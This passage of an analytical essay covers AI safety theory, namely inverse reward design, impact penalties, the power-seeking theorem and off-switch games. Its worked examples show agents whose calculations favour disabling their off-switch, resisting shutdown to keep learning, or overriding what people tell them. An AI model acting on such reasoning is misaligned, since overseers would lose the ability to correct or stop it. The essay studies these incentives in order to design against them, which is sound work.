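In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied similar caution to the reward function by treating it as evidence of what the designers want. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes the stated reward usually produces good results in the training environment. If that environment contained no vases, every possible value for a vase explains the designers' choice equally well, so the agent remains uncertain about their value and can plan cautiously around them.

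Planning for the worst case also requires a baseline, as the original vase example shows. Suppose an unbroken vase is worth either 0 or 10, and the owners will say which at noon. If the agent scores an unbroken vase as a gain, going through all day is worth 7 in both cases, while waiting and then following the owners' decision is worth 6 or 10, respectively. Waiting has the lower worst case, so the agent smashes the vase. If the agent instead scores a broken vase as a loss, going through is worth 7 or −3 and waiting is worth 6 or 0, so the agent spares the vase. An agent that compared averages would choose the same plan under either scoring, because the facts are the same and the change in scoring shifts every plan's average by the same amount.

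*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparison with the reward of some baseline features as one way to make the plan cautious. Inverse reward design can therefore involve the same problem of choosing a baseline that penalties have. It also needs a starting set of possible reward functions. If none of these functions depends on vases, the agent cannot be uncertain about the value of vases.

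### Precaution against surprises

The economics paper *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) studies a planner who knows that their list of possibilities is incomplete. The planner cannot name the missing possibilities but can infer from past surprises that more are likely. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make poorly understood options look better than they are. A rule in favor of precaution can offset that bias.

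Grant and Quiggin concede that, under the planner's own model, such a rule can never raise expected welfare and may lower it. This matches the one-line proof that a penalty cannot help a Bayes-adaptive agent. Only an observer aware of every relevant possibility could calculate the rule's benefit, so the planner has to rely on the record of past surprises.

Suppose developing the valley now pays 4 and waiting is worth 3. Records show that one in ten developed valleys held something valuable that nobody had listed. It always came to light before the second period, and the average loss was 20. Developing is then worth 4 − 2 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, because a planner who has waited will leave the valley alone in the one case in ten where something valuable is found. The planner should therefore wait, even without knowing what might be found.

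A Bayesian could try to include this as a hypothesis called "something else", with a probability of 10% and a loss of 20. But Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis according to how likely it makes each observation, and "something else" makes no particular observation likely. A survey of this valley's plants would therefore leave its probability unchanged, and only a longer record of surprises could revise it. In the valley, the catch-all hypothesis has the same effect as a penalty of 1.7 on early development, so at this point the prior and the penalty differ mostly in how the calculation is written.

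Grant and Quiggin cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, since doing nothing has risks too. They agree that their own strong version, which rules out any plan open to unfavorable surprises, can be too conservative. A modified version allows such plans if a fallback limits the damage. Their argument works best when one option is well understood and the other is not. It gives little guidance when leaving the valley wild could also bring unfavorable surprises.

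### Errors in the penalty itself

A penalty can correct for errors in the agent's beliefs only if it contains information that those beliefs lack, and designers can make mistakes in a penalty just as they can in a prior. Suppose the designers tell the overconfident valley agent to use the QOV as its penalty for developing. The agent calculates the QOV from its own 90% prior, gets 0.6, and still develops, by 6.2 to 5.4. It would have waited if the designers had set the penalty at 2.4 themselves.

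AUP meets this condition only partly, because the agent computes the penalty with its own world-model. If the model wrongly predicts that vases bounce, the penalty for knocking one over is zero. AUP can therefore protect better against errors in the reward function than against errors in the world-model.

The auxiliary goals can also be wrong. In the earlier AUP example, the goals were to put flowers in the vase and to lay a carpet, and any λ above 10.2 protected the vase. If the designers leave out the flower goal, smashing the vase changes only the value for the carpet goal, from 6 to 7. The penalty before weighting is then ⅙, so λ has to exceed 42 to protect the vase, and a λ of 11 is no longer enough. A bad baseline can make the penalty worse than having none, as when the agent took a diner's sushi off the conveyor belt.

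Errors in λ are easier to tolerate, since any penalty less than twice the right size still reduces the largest possible loss. Overman and Bayati's method, published in May 2026, tunes λ from observed losses. It doesn't need a correct prior, but the penalty increases only after some harm has occurred.

A fallible penalty can still be useful if it fails in different cases from the prior. Suppose the prior misses a danger one time in ten and the penalty misses it one time in five. If the failures are independent, both miss it only one time in fifty. If both depend on the same faulty world-model, they may fail together, in which case the penalty adds little protection.

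This is a reason to keep the penalty separate from the rest of the agent and simple enough to check. Carey wants a shutdown mechanism small enough to verify, so that it works even when the prior or the reward function is wrong. AUP is not that simple, because the agent has to solve a planning problem for every auxiliary goal. A fixed penalty on a short list of irreversible acts would be easier to verify, but it would cover only the acts its designers thought to list.

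## Whose options are kept open, and who learns what

Even with a correct prior and exact planning, a Bayes-adaptive agent keeps open only the options that serve its own objective. Suppose the vase robot has gone around the vase all morning, and there is an even chance that the owners will switch it off at noon to save electricity, which its reward function doesn't count. Its score for the day will average 8 if it stays on, and will be 5 if they switch it off and nobody touches the vase. Disabling the switch therefore raises the robot's expected score from 6.5 to 8.

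The gap of 3 between 8 and 5 is the vase's QOV of 2 plus its SOV of 1. The robot spared the vase in the morning because of these values, and at noon they give it a reason to stay on. The robot is right about the vase, but its objective leaves out the electricity and the owners' wish to decide for themselves.

Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, don't depend on which other options are available, and concern only the likely outcomes, not the button itself. Such an agent reliably prevents shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and causes shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when somebody does.

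### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many reward functions give an agent such an incentive. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

The expectation is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula leaves out the reward for $s$, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently off stays in one state, so its power is ½. A robot that can stay permanently in either of two states will pick the one with the higher reward, so its power is ⅔, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

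This formula takes the best plan for each case before averaging, as does the economists' value of waiting with learning. Power is therefore a state's option value to an agent that will learn its reward function before its next move.

The theorem covers agents that follow an optimal policy in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the state. It also requires that, under some relabelling of the states, the options open after one action contain a copy of the options open after another. Shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way then produces a set of reward functions, and the action that leaves more options is optimal for at least half of them.

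Suppose a robot cares only about its long-run average reward. It can let its owners switch it off, or stay on and settle permanently in the kitchen or the hall. We can assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to "off", "kitchen" and "hall" in six ways. Being off is best in two of them and staying on is best in four. Whenever being off is best, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes staying on best, so staying on must be best in at least half of the assignments. That share rises with more places to settle. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share from half to three-quarters in one small example, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

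The theorem counts reward functions, but designers don't choose them at random. Its result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If rewards are independent random draws and the agent cares only about the next one, it has no tendency to choose the side with more options. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent may find power useful without being willing to sacrifice everything else for it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He concludes that the theorem does not show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The argument here requires only the weaker conclusion that an agent's own option value often favors staying switched on and acquiring resources, and that nothing in the calculation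 makes the agent keep its overseers' options open.

### Why AUP charges for gains in ability

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so that it also discourages an agent from avoiding shutdown. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the aim is for the agent to remain able to pursue the correct goal and for the designers to remain able to give it that goal.

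No calculation of quasi-option value produces a charge on gains. An agent that trusts its own later choices can always leave an extra option unused, so having the option cannot lower its expected value. Let $\Delta$ be the change that an action makes to the value of some auxiliary goal. AUP's charge, before scaling, splits into two parts:

$$|\Delta| = -\Delta + 2\max(\Delta, 0)$$

The first part is the loss of option value, which becomes a bonus when the agent gains ability. The second part replaces that bonus with a penalty. Suppose the vase robot's only auxiliary goal is the same as its main goal. Disabling the switch raises the attainable value by 1.5, so an option-value calculation gives the robot a bonus of 1.5, while AUP penalizes it by 1.5 times the penalty weight. Without scaling, any weight above 1 makes the robot leave the switch alone.

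This part of the penalty protects the owners' authority. Suppose the owners see a one-in-ten chance that the robot will cause a loss of 50 unless they can stop it, so the switch is worth 5 to them. AUP uses the robot's gain in ability as a proxy for the owners' loss of control instead of calculating that value. This works when the same act causes both, but the robot also gains ability by charging its battery, without taking control from anyone.

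Some newer proposals treat human authority as a separate consideration. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a human who sends a shutdown command along with their other preferences and requires that the preferences about shutdown not depend on the others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) proposes treating a human override as a cost term that is the same whatever the agent's goal.

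For a Bayes-adaptive agent, a penalty on gains does not double-count anything, because the agent's own calculation treats those gains as benefits. But whenever the penalty changes a decision, it lowers expected reward as the agent calculates it. A defender of the Bayesian view would add that the penalty is unnecessary, because in the off-switch game a robot that is unsure what people want defers to them without one. *The Veto Variable* lists three conditions for that result: the robot's uncertainty must be well calibrated, the human's decisions must be a good enough guide to what the human wants, and the robot must have no other way to get the same information.

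### Other sources of information and human error

*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges the last condition in its conclusion. If the robot can learn about people's wishes in another way, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Suppose an action is worth +6 or −6 to the owners with equal probability, so deferring to them is worth 3. If the owners' diary would also tell the robot which case holds, the robot can get the same information without a working switch, so disabling the switch and reading the diary is worth 3 too. If, in the bad case, a robot that is still on could do another job worth 2, disabling the switch is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4, which is more than deferring.

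Human error has a similar effect. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of deferring for any pattern of mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $g$ its average benefit when it is good, and $h$ its average harm when it is bad. Suppose the human allows a good action with probability $r_+$ and stops a bad one with probability $r_-$. In this notation, deferring is worth

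$$p\,r_+\,g - (1-p)(1-r_-)\,h$$

Acting without asking is worth $pg - (1-p)h$. Deferring is better only if the expected harm the human would prevent, $(1-p)\,r_-\,h$, exceeds the expected benefit the human would block, $p(1-r_+)g$. When the possible benefit and harm are equal and the human is equally reliable in both cases, a robot that thinks the action is probably good should defer only if the human's probability of being right is higher than the robot's probability that the action is good. For example, a robot that is 90% sure the action is good should defer only to a human who is right more than 90% of the time.

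*The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. When the robot's belief about the action's worth $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. In the car example, $\sigma^2$ is small because the car has little uncertainty about where to go, and $\pi'$ is close to zero because the toddler's choices have little to do with good driving.

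Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as someone who picks the worst option. In their own model, a person compares pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and tends to err when the two are nearly equal. The person chooses correctly about 84% of the time when the difference is as large as the noise in their judgment, and almost always when it is three times as large. The robot learns the person's tastes from these comparisons. Even with this milder kind of error, Benavoli and colleagues find that the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is still uncertain about those tastes, and that it has less reason to defer as it learns them better.

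### When the agent knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops that assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational and the payoffs shared. In its main example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoff for not running the code is 0.

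| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the human refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so the human agrees. The overall average is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer that any code the assistant asks about is modern, and allows it only on version 2.0, so asking is worth 2.5 on average. This raises the overall average to 1.75, which *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows is the best possible.

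The assistant still learns something when it asks, but if the human decides without knowing what the assistant knows, that information goes unused. The assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, or if it can report everything it has seen. With a full report, the human would run the code only in the +3 and +5 cases, for an average of 2.

Partial fixes can backfire. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a human who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always asks. If the human sees the whole number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one type of code without asking. According to the paper, people may still not welcome this strategy, because the shared payoffs may not capture everything they want, including their reasons for wanting to be asked.

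### An agent that doubts itself or its overseers

Neth gives two more reasons why a rational robot might not defer. One is that it may be unsure it will update its beliefs correctly. *Rational Aversion to Information* describes Ann, who can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. If she sees the first toss and updates properly, she will think the same result has a two-thirds chance of coming up again. A bet on that result that wins or loses $1 is then worth $⅓. But she might overreact, become 90% sure of a repeat, and choose a bet that wins $2 or loses $10. By her present beliefs, that bet is worth −$2.

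If Ann thinks she will overreact with probability $\varepsilon$, looking is worth $⅓(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon$. Declining to bet is worth 0, so she should refuse to look if $\varepsilon$ is above one in seven. An agent with such doubts can do better by deciding now than by waiting for news, so a robot in Ann's position has a reason not to ask its owners anything.

The other reason is that people may not reveal what they really want. They may lie, deceive themselves or be misheard. In the earlier example, the robot is 90% sure Alice wants the expensive hotel, and asking her is worth 40.5 while booking at once is worth 40. If her answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the value of asking falls to $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$. Neth finds that the robot should book without asking once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.

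This is consistent with Good's theorem, because deferring to Alice is different from learning from her. A robot that defers must do what she says, but one that only listens can still book the hotel after she says no. With a 2% error rate, the listening robot would ignore her answer, so listening is worth 40, the same as booking at once. The value of information has fallen to zero, and deferring is now worth less than booking at once.

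Neth accepts that overruling Alice can be reasonable if the robot's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and now they have to get the prior right, which may be just as hard. A robot with the wrong prior could do permanent damage. Neth borrows an example from Stuart Russell in which a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that is confident enough in the plan, and doubtful enough about people's answers, would carry it out without asking.

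### Fully updated deference

An agent can learn everything its overseers have to teach, even if they are perfectly honest and rational. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has raised this as an objection to using an AI's uncertainty to control it. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates the objection with an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely. When the AI starts to act on one of them and sees its programmers reach for the off-switch, it concludes that one of the other two must be right.

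Suppose a compromise between the two remaining functions would be worth 5. People left to themselves would achieve 6, because they know which function is right. An AI that also knew this could achieve 10. If the AI must choose between the compromise and shutdown, it lets people switch it off. But it can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then achieve 10.

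A non-anticipating planner would not foresee that it will learn this, so it compares 5 with 6 and accepts shutdown. A Bayes-adaptive agent does foresee it, so it compares 10 with 6 and resists. The foresight that protected the valley makes this agent harder to stop, because the value of learning now counts in favor of staying on.

According to Arbital, an AI will defer to people only if it believes it can learn which function is right by watching them. It accepts shutdown because it expects people to act well according to the true function, so their behavior must carry evidence about that function. If designers made the AI believe that no observation could settle the question, it would maximize the average of the remaining functions and gain nothing by deferring.

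The reply is that an agent with a correct prior should act at this point. If it has learned what people want as well as anyone could, stopping it loses 4 by their own standards. Arbital's article says that designers who could specify such a prior could let the AI proceed, but argues that every prior anyone knows how to write down would lead the AI to a goal far from what people want. The AI would then defend that goal as firmly as if the designers had programmed it in directly, and resist attempts to change its prior.

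Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports Russell's reply that the objection assumes a prior that gives the truth no probability. He argued that a robot with a broad prior would not become certain of a terrible goal, and that it would ask permission even to keep observing unless observing was sure to be harmless. He added that a robot could serve people well even if its prior left out their exact utility function, as long as the prior included one that would give them 99.9% of the attainable utility.

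Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee that moment and start protecting itself earlier. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

Russell has to assume that the prior includes something close to what people want, and that the AI's model of human behavior is accurate enough for evidence to lead the AI to it. Skalse and Abate's worst-case results about slightly wrong models make the second assumption hard to guarantee. Yudkowsky has to assume that any prior people can actually write will lead the AI to a goal that would be disastrous to pursue, and that the AI's evidence will not reveal the mistake. Carey's robot with the wrong sign is a small example of such an error,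 but it does not show that every feasible prior has one.

The designers' doubts are harder to put into the prior here than they were in the valley. The designers want the AI to believe that its reasoning about human wishes will be wrong even after it accounts for that possibility. But an ordinary Bayesian agent given this warning updates on it and then trusts the result. Arbital compares the belief the designers want to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told a traveller that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the wrong one.

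A penalty for avoiding shutdown can work even if the AI doesn't share the designers' doubts. In the example, any penalty above 4 makes the AI accept being switched off. People lose 4 if its prior is right, but gain 26 if its prior is wrong and its plan would be worth −20 to them. If the designers can't set a better penalty, they should impose this one when they put the probability of a wrong prior above 4/30, or about 13%.
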